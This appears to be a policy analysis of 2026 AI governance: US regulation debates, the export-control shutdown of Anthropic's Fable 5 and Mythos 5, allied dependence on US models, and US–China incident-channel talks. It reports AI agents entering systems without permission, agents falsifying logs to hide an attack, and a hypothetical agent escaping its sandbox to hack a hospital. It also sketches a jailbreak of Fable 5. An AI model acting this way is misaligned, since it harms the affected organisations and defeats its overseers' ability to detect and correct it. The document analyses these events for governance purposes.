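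Five days later CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails." But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added, "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). That is false, because China has binding rules for public chatbots, though not for the most severe frontier risks. Trump did not say which guardrails he would accept.

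Sacks made a different case against new rules that week, predicting that Democrats would create a federal AI department with power over releases and use it to censor opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* raises some of the same concerns and cites the Trump administration's use of its evaluation framework as a warning about arbitrary power. It proposes limiting government action to clearly defined catastrophes. Anthropic had pitched lawmakers a draft bill with such a limit, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, the same thresholds as in California's law.

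Several proposals were on the table by early December:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws survive and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report.
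- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in court.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, would allow the secretary of homeland security to order an AI product shut down.

More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November.

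Trump can veto any of these bills. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With the majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Public opinion might help them. Wiblin cites polling that found four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But voters often support a general aim more readily than a particular bill.

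States may not wait for the federal government to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He objects to a proposed three-year federal override of state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

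### Whether safety rules would change the ranking

The China argument holds only if a rule slows American developers enough to matter. None of the companies or politicians described here has published evidence of how many months an existing safety rule delays progress.

If the developer keeps working on its next model meanwhile, a review before release delays the public release by a fixed time and doesn't change which country has the better model in its laboratories. If the US lead is three months, the low end of Sacks's estimate, a 30-day wait cuts the lead in released models to about two months, and a 90-day wait removes it. If the lead is a year, as Trump claims, US companies would still release an equivalent model nine to eleven months before Chinese companies.

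Rules that slow research itself would matter more, because the delay accumulates. Suppose both countries advance at the same pace until regulation slows the United States by 10%. A three-month lead would then disappear in two and a half years, and a one-year lead in ten. But there is no sign that laws like California's SB 53 slow research by anything close to 10%. Most of the leading American developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law mostly required them to continue.

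Industry's best argument is about the combined burden of different state laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warns that states may define AI products differently, and that the costs fall most heavily on smaller businesses. If all fifty states had incompatible testing rules, compliance could take up a lot of researchers' time. However, the frontier AI laws in California and New York apply to only a few large developers, and New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's.

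The record since 2025 does not fit the prediction of decline either. In the 15 months between Sacks's estimate and Trump's, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's law took effect, yet the claimed American lead grew from a few months to a year or more. This is weak evidence, since neither man explained his method and China was short of chips throughout, but it is still a problem for officials who cite those leads while warning that regulation will lose them.

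Other decisions could affect the US lead over China far more than a month's review. In May 2026, Trump refused to sign the draft order because he wanted to protect that lead. Lau and colleagues report that his Commerce Department had by then approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for Chinese buyers, though Beijing let few of them in.

The argument is much stronger against a long pause that China does not match. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected Democratic senator, campaigned for a pause in frontier development and an agency that could shut laboratories down. A one-year halt would use up all of the lead that Sacks described and most or all of the lead that Trump claims. A licensing requirement with no deadline for the regulator's decision could have a similar effect.

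Some safety rules might even protect the US lead over China. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and suggests that Congress require the companies to improve security before training more powerful models. Stronger security would cost developers money and might slow them down, but a single theft could give China a frontier model without the expense of training it.

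## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and other countries' dependence on US firms

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use it to break into old software as well as defenders to repair it, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had chosen for a programme called Project Glasswing.

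### Who could use Mythos Preview

The first group had about 50 members, including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic did not name most of the others. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published an assessment. Most other European authorities knew very little about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and that only Germany's confirmed it was discussing the model with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test it.

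The Decoder blames a lack of technical capacity rather than the EU's rules, since Anthropic had signed the bloc's code of practice. The British institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office has over 125 employees but had struggled to recruit from industry. The AI Act did not help much either. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting it, pointed out that its binding duties would have applied if Anthropic had put the model on the market.

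Bank supervisors were especially worried, because a bank that can't run Mythos can't check which flaws the model would find in its systems. Michael Theurer, Germany's chief banking supervisor, urged European governments to "approach the company, or rather the United States". In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives two reported reasons. Officials had security concerns, and they also feared, for reasons unrelated to safety, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without hindering the government's own use.

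Anthropic required clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, Quartz (2026) reports. The company had chosen the first users itself, but by May it was sharing the decision with the US government. The two then allowed a wider release. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

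### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released two successors on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic had told the government about the launch beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, while a similar source told Axios only that they had not objected.

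On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, prohibiting Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic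 couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption applied only to Mythos 5 and covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

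| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, evening | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | A government-approved list of US organisations |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | The approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The last entry in the table is odd because since 30 June no licence had been needed to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, yet Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. Washington could influence who received the model even without a formal restriction.

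The order disrupted ordinary customers less than it disrupted security teams that had planned to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's earlier models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. It is unclear whether ENISA was one of the affected security teams. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the institutions that Washington cut off, but also says it had only been in talks about access.

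### A licence requirement for one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published rules that apply to every exporter. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The company must comply as soon as it receives the letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

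In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a BIS regulation that covers goods or technology at risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

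Neither ground obviously covers a person typing questions into a chatbot. The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of model weights, but a Fable 5 customer in Toronto receives only the model's answers, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress had also not passed the bill on remote access, and BIS had restricted the renting of chips in November without it.

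The worldwide scope was also new. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But while the regulation on military intelligence applies to named countries, the letter applied to every foreigner. The letter even covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

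An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The department lifted the requirement, which may have made a court less likely to settle the question. If no court does, a later administration could send another company a similar letter, and that company would know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

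### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials told reporters that the jailbreak had prompted the decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

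Anthropic replied that there was little to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a specific codebase and repair its flaws. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to the whole industry. It had said at launch that no developer could yet make a model immune to every jailbreak.

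The disagreement is about what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other models did not. Anthropic later reran the tasks in Amazon's report and says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tried could do the same. If these results are right, a Chinese spy would have gained nothing from the examples in the report.

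However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and it tested only the tasks in the report, so its tests can't rule out that the same technique would have worked on harder code that weaker models could not handle. Some outside evidence supports the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, called the government's reaction "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own technical case.

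Even if the jailbreak was dangerous, a rule based on nationality was a poor remedy. A criminal in the United States could have used the same technique, and the letter did not restrict Americans. Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, so most of the people who newly lost access on paper were citizens of friendly countries. The most likely explanation is that the administration wanted the model withdrawn quickly, had no law that let it recall an unsafe model, and used export controls because they were the closest legal tool it had.

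Some observers suspected that the administration issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it insisted on conditions for military use. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, but called it "simply cartoonish". According to Fortune (2026), he also pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain.

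The feud may explain how abruptly the government acted, but not why it also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. An official had already told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime", although Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out a mandatory licence.

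By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also made commitments to the US government, including expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would score a technique on how far it exceeds existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If developers adopt the scale, US firms will have set another industry practice with little input from foreign governments.

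### How allies and customers reacted

Britain had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But when the prime minister's office asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on too few American providers, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder, which also found European experts divided over what to do next.

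The G7 summit in Evian opened three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". French president Emmanuel Macron promoted a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. According to a source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, the partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to defend themselves against rivals such as China. Lutnick had cited the same rivalry as a reason to shut allies out.

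Macron expected progress within weeks, but on 1 July the Commission was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission had access to a cyber model from OpenAI by then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, had raised the matter directly with the Trump administration, and an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on technology. Regnier said EU law would not be part of any deal.

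European governments still moved closer to the United States in other areas. In late June the EU and several European countries joined Pax Silica, the American group on AI supply chains. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would "build around" the parts of the American system they could not use.

In France, the order strengthened calls for the government to support Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published proposals for European digital autonomy on 15 June. The council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that governments were coming to treat cutting off foreign users as normal. It would take years to turn the proposals into a model comparable to Fable 5.

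A law firm's guide in National Law Review (2026) advised businesses to find out which of their tools used the restricted models and whether any foreign employee could reach those models, even indirectly. Many programs send text to a model without the user knowing which one, so a German engineer at an American firm could have caused a violation by opening a sales application. Buyers who expect more such orders have reason to write contracts that let them switch models quickly, or to choose a model that runs on their own machines.

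Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might give a big boost to open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to DW, more than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the curbs deprived defenders of their strongest tools while China's abilities were advancing rapidly. China itself lost almost nothing, since Anthropic had never allowed it access.

### Harm from a system abroad

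Foreign governments also have to deal with American AI that accesses their systems without permission. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told of the breach only after a delay, and a hearing followed in October. By contrast, when the US government wrote to Anthropic, the company switched off two models within five hours of receiving the letter.

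The newest rules on reporting AI incidents would not have given the Australian government a right to prompt notice. California's frontier law requires developers to report to California, New York's will require them to report to New York, and the EU's rules require reports to European authorities. A company could meet all these deadlines without telling the country where the harm occurred.

Australia can still question OpenAI in public, investigate under its own laws on privacy and unauthorised access to computers, and make rapid notice a condition of government contracts. The company has a commercial reason to cooperate if it wants to sell to Australian agencies and hospitals. But it holds the most important evidence, such as the agent's logs and instructions. An Australian regulator can find out what happened to the portal much more easily than why the agent went there or whether it would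 do so again.

Withdrawing a product from sale would not solve the problem either. An agent running on a server in Texas can reach an Australian website whether or not the company sells anything in Australia. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have a similar gap, because they depend largely on whether a developer has put a model on the European market. A middle power would gain more from an agreement that obliged US developers to notify any affected government within a fixed time, preserve the logs and share them with its investigators. Such an agreement would be much easier to enforce with Washington's consent, but a government could start by writing the same terms into its own contracts.

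### The choices open to middle powers

Building its own frontier model gives a country the most independence but is also the most expensive option. The €200 billion in AI investment plans that the European Commission presented in Paris in 2025 is less than private investors put into American AI that year alone. The Decoder also finds that Europe is behind in compute, capital and frontier laboratories. The US government couldn't switch off a model whose weights are on a server in Lyon, but it could still refuse to license the American chips needed for the next one.

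Open-weight models are a cheaper way to prepare for a cut-off. If Anthropic's tests are right, a free Chinese model could already do the routine security work that caused the June dispute. It could not replace Mythos 5 on harder tasks, and a defence ministry may not want to depend on a Chinese developer for updates. A government could still keep such a model ready so that hospitals and tax offices could continue to work if access were cut off. Spreading contracts among several US firms offers less protection than it seems to, because in late June the US government was restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

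Pooling resources makes most sense for testing. France, Spain and Germany each have their own bodies working on AI or cybersecurity, alongside the EU's AI Office. Together they could pay for the kind of technical staff that won the British institute early access to models. This approach has limits, though, because Anthropic shared a model with the institute on the strength of its expertise, but that expertise had no effect on the Commerce Department.

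The remaining option for middle powers is to bargain with Washington. They have things the United States wants, including Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chipmaking tools, sites for data centres and large markets for American software. In return they could ask for advance notice of restrictions, a statement of reasons, and continued access to models that their essential services already use. They would get more by asking together, but each government is tempted to seek its own exemption, as Britain did in June, and Washington can grant favours to one ally at a time. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should have a part in the process. A country that expects to be treated as a trusted partner has less reason to press for other countries' access.

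A place on the list of exempt organisations may also offer little security. When Lutnick exempted the first organisations on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An agreement would need to limit that right before a hospital or central bank could rely on its exemption.

The EU could also use the enforcement powers over general-purpose models that it gained in August 2026. According to IAPP, Regnier said that spring that the Commission would use these powers to secure access to Mythos if needed. They may work against a reluctant company, but would be much harder to use if the US government had forbidden the company to comply, since the Commission would then be threatening to fine Anthropic for obeying American law.

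## US–China talks on AI risk, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risk and a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two countries had tried a dialogue once before, when Joe Biden was president, but it lasted one day. Australia, a US ally, had to wait to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. With the new channel, China may hear about a similar incident sooner.

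### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

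The American delegation wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI systems and had ruled out bargaining over export controls. According to the White House, it also raised China's misuse of AI. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry stressed its objections to US restrictions on Chinese AI and its wish for the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

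Both governments called the meeting constructive, but no second round followed, probably mainly because the two sides' agendas differed. Neither had much to gain from another meeting if Beijing would repeat its complaint about chips and Washington would still not discuss them. The Chinese diplomat, who was responsible for relations with America, was also better placed to make that complaint than to compare methods of testing models. By autumn the US election was approaching, and Beijing could not know whether the next president would want the talks.

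### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The agreement covers the decision to use a weapon but does not mention the information behind that decision. If early-warning software falsely indicates that missiles will land in ten minutes, and another program ranks the possible responses, a president still makes the decision but has very little time to discover the error. The agreement also does not define "control", which could mean anything from questioning the software's advice to pressing a button to confirm it. It has no provision for inspection, and neither country would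 readily let the other examine the software in its nuclear command system.

Neither government gave up much, since neither was known to be planning to let AI launch its missiles. But the agreement showed that they could settle a narrow point about AI while their dispute over chips worsened. Two weeks later, the US government restricted exports of the memory that AI chips need.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

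Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose more narrowly, speaking of a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

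That aim would be hardest on Chinese developers, because nobody can control who uses the open-weight models they release. If Washington pressed the point, it would be asking Beijing to hold back the releases that have won Chinese companies users around the world.

Bessent also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo, speaking for China after the September summit, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but still wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance.

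The first session took place in September during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, which described it as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that keeping disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, but the governments held the AI dialogue within the trade talks.

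Unlike the Geneva process, the trade negotiations take place regularly and involve senior officials. But either government could now cancel a meeting about runaway agents because of a quarrel over tariffs. The arrangement also gives Bessent the leading role, although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tests frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has disagreed with Bessent about selling chips to China.

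Two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). The summit still produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents. It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

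Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two agreements but kept the word "artificial". Trump made clear he did not intend to share technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could matter if an AI incident involved a military network.

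### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. The Treasury released his prepared text. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They were also setting up the channel so either country could promptly report a serious incident involving its models. He warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

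Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report in Global Times. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which is narrower than what Xi called for.

Even Bessent's own account leaves the scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then refers to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". A rule about any military decision would prohibit a drone from picking its own target in a small skirmish, but a rule about major operations might allow it. The Chinese account is compatible with either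 version because it does not single out military AI.

Trump made an even broader announcement at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In that article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

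| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol, particularly to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, with the next round in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

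It is unclear whether the governments held the exchange promised for November as a separate meeting. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in November, so both governments can claim to have kept the promise. But the presidents also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan in an hour, which can't have left much time to compare methods of testing models.

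The Board of Trade, which the same two presidents created, has moved faster. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the board met by video on 13 November and was about to convene a working group on farm products. Soybeans are easier to negotiate than AI because they are measured in standard units, while the two sides have no agreed definition of an AI incident.

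### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel should stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubts that Beijing or Washington could currently reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

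Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks each government would have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents domestically before the two governments could agree on how serious an incident must be for them to notify each other. He told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel would also need dedicated technical staff and protection for sensitive information.

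A hypothetical case shows how these parts depend on one another. Suppose an American company is training an agent to find software flaws. At eight on a Friday evening in California, the agent escapes its test environment, rents servers with a stolen account and starts breaking into other machines. One of them belongs to a hospital in Chengdu, where it is late on Saturday morning. The hospital loses its patient records and starts turning ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia, and to them it could easily look like an American intelligence operation.

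If the channel worked, the next few hours might go like this:

1. The company notices the unusual traffic, stops the training run and reports the escape to a designated US office.
2. A technical officer there checks the report against the agreed threshold. A hospital that can't treat patients would meet almost any threshold.
3. The officer calls a counterpart in China and gives the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agent is using and the best way to block it. The officer also warns that copies may still be running on rented servers.
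4. The Chinese office alerts the hospital and other likely targets, then reports back on whether the agent is still active.
5. Both sides preserve their logs for a later investigation.

Several of these steps would probably fail today. No federal law requires the company to make the report in the first step. California's law requires a report, but to the state, and the deadline depends on whether someone's life is in immediate danger. The company might not know whether anyone is in danger, because it can see its agent's traffic but not what is happening to people in Chengdu. China's rules on generative AI require reports about illegal content, which would help little if a Chinese agent broke into a hospital in Ohio.

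Setting the threshold for an alert is harder than the hospital case suggests. Triolo thinks unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Suppose a country's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and one in a million ends in unauthorised access. Triolo's trigger would then produce ten alerts a day, most of them trivial, and staff might miss the one that mattered. Waiting for serious harm would mean fewer alerts, but the warning might arrive after the hospital had lost its records.

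It could help if the technical offices exchanged routine reports of unauthorised access weekly, and telephoned when an agent was still active or had reached a hospital, power grid or military system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. She also distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning channel is best suited to accidents, because a government behind a deliberate attack has no reason to announce it.

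That creates another problem, because a government could launch an attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. To be credible, the reassurance would have to include information an attacker would prefer to hide. Addresses and account details that let the Chinese investigators shut the agent out are better evidence of an accident than a promise from Washington. They would not be conclusive, though, because an attacker that had already got what it wanted could hand them over.

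Sharing sensitive information is perhaps the most awkward part. To stop the agent, China might need to know which software flaw it had used, though it would not need the model's weights or training data. If American hospitals ran the same software, telling Beijing about the flaw before a repair was ready could help Chinese hackers break into them, but withholding the information would leave other Chinese hospitals exposed. The governments could agree in advance to share temporary protective measures first and full details only when a repair was available. Chan has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

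By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a natural candidate to staff the American side. But it also evaluates Chinese models as an adversary's systems, so Beijing might hesitate to send it details of a Chinese AI failure.

### What only the companies know

The Chengdu case begins on a company's computers. A US official can't warn Beijing about an escape that nobody has reported, and the company itself might not know about it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended. VOA adds that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Even a hotline between governments that was staffed around the clock might therefore have carried no warning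 that week.

Washington depends heavily on the companies' goodwill. Bessent said in May that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he called "very good partners". In the White House Accord, companies promised to appoint independent auditors, but these auditors report to the companies' own boards. A company that tells the government about an escape might expect lawsuits, a fall in its share price and questions from Congress. If the government then passes the report to Beijing, the company might worry that Chinese competitors will learn how its agents work. Congress could reduce these fears by requiring prompt reports while limiting how officials may use them, much as aviation regulators in many countries protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

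Beijing could probably impose a reporting duty faster than Washington, given its existing powers over developers. But it would have the same difficulty learning about incidents that companies had missed or hidden. Chinese companies' preference for open-weight models creates another difficulty. If someone in Brazil runs a modified Chinese model that attacks a hospital in Ohio, the original developer may have no logs and no way to stop it.

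Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants American companies to disclose their risks first. There is a reasonable case for this. American companies build most of the leading models, and the runaway agents that caused alarm in 2026 came from American laboratories. China can't prepare for a risk known only inside those laboratories.

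But the demand would also suit Beijing in its competition with Washington. Chinese developers would learn what to aim for from a detailed account of what an unreleased American model can do, and a description of its weaknesses could help an attacker. A Chinese company that publishes little might have had just as many accidents as OpenAI. American companies have already disclosed a good deal, for example in OpenAI's August report and in Anthropic's admission in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

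The two sides could start with these public cases, since American companies have already borne the consequences of disclosing them. Chinese experts could question the published findings and then present a comparable incident of their own. If Beijing had none, Washington would have reason to ask how hard Chinese companies were looking for such incidents.

### Whether the talks mainly give Beijing time

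Some analysts think the summits benefit China because they delay a confrontation. Kuo Yu-jen, of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said after Shenzhen that Xi's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing would carry out its promises step by step. China's record on trade supports these views. Its rare-earth exports remained well below their earlier level, and apart from soybeans, it had made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised.

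Their argument is weaker for AI. Time would help Beijing most if the talks led Washington to relax its chip controls or slow its own developers, and neither has happened. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

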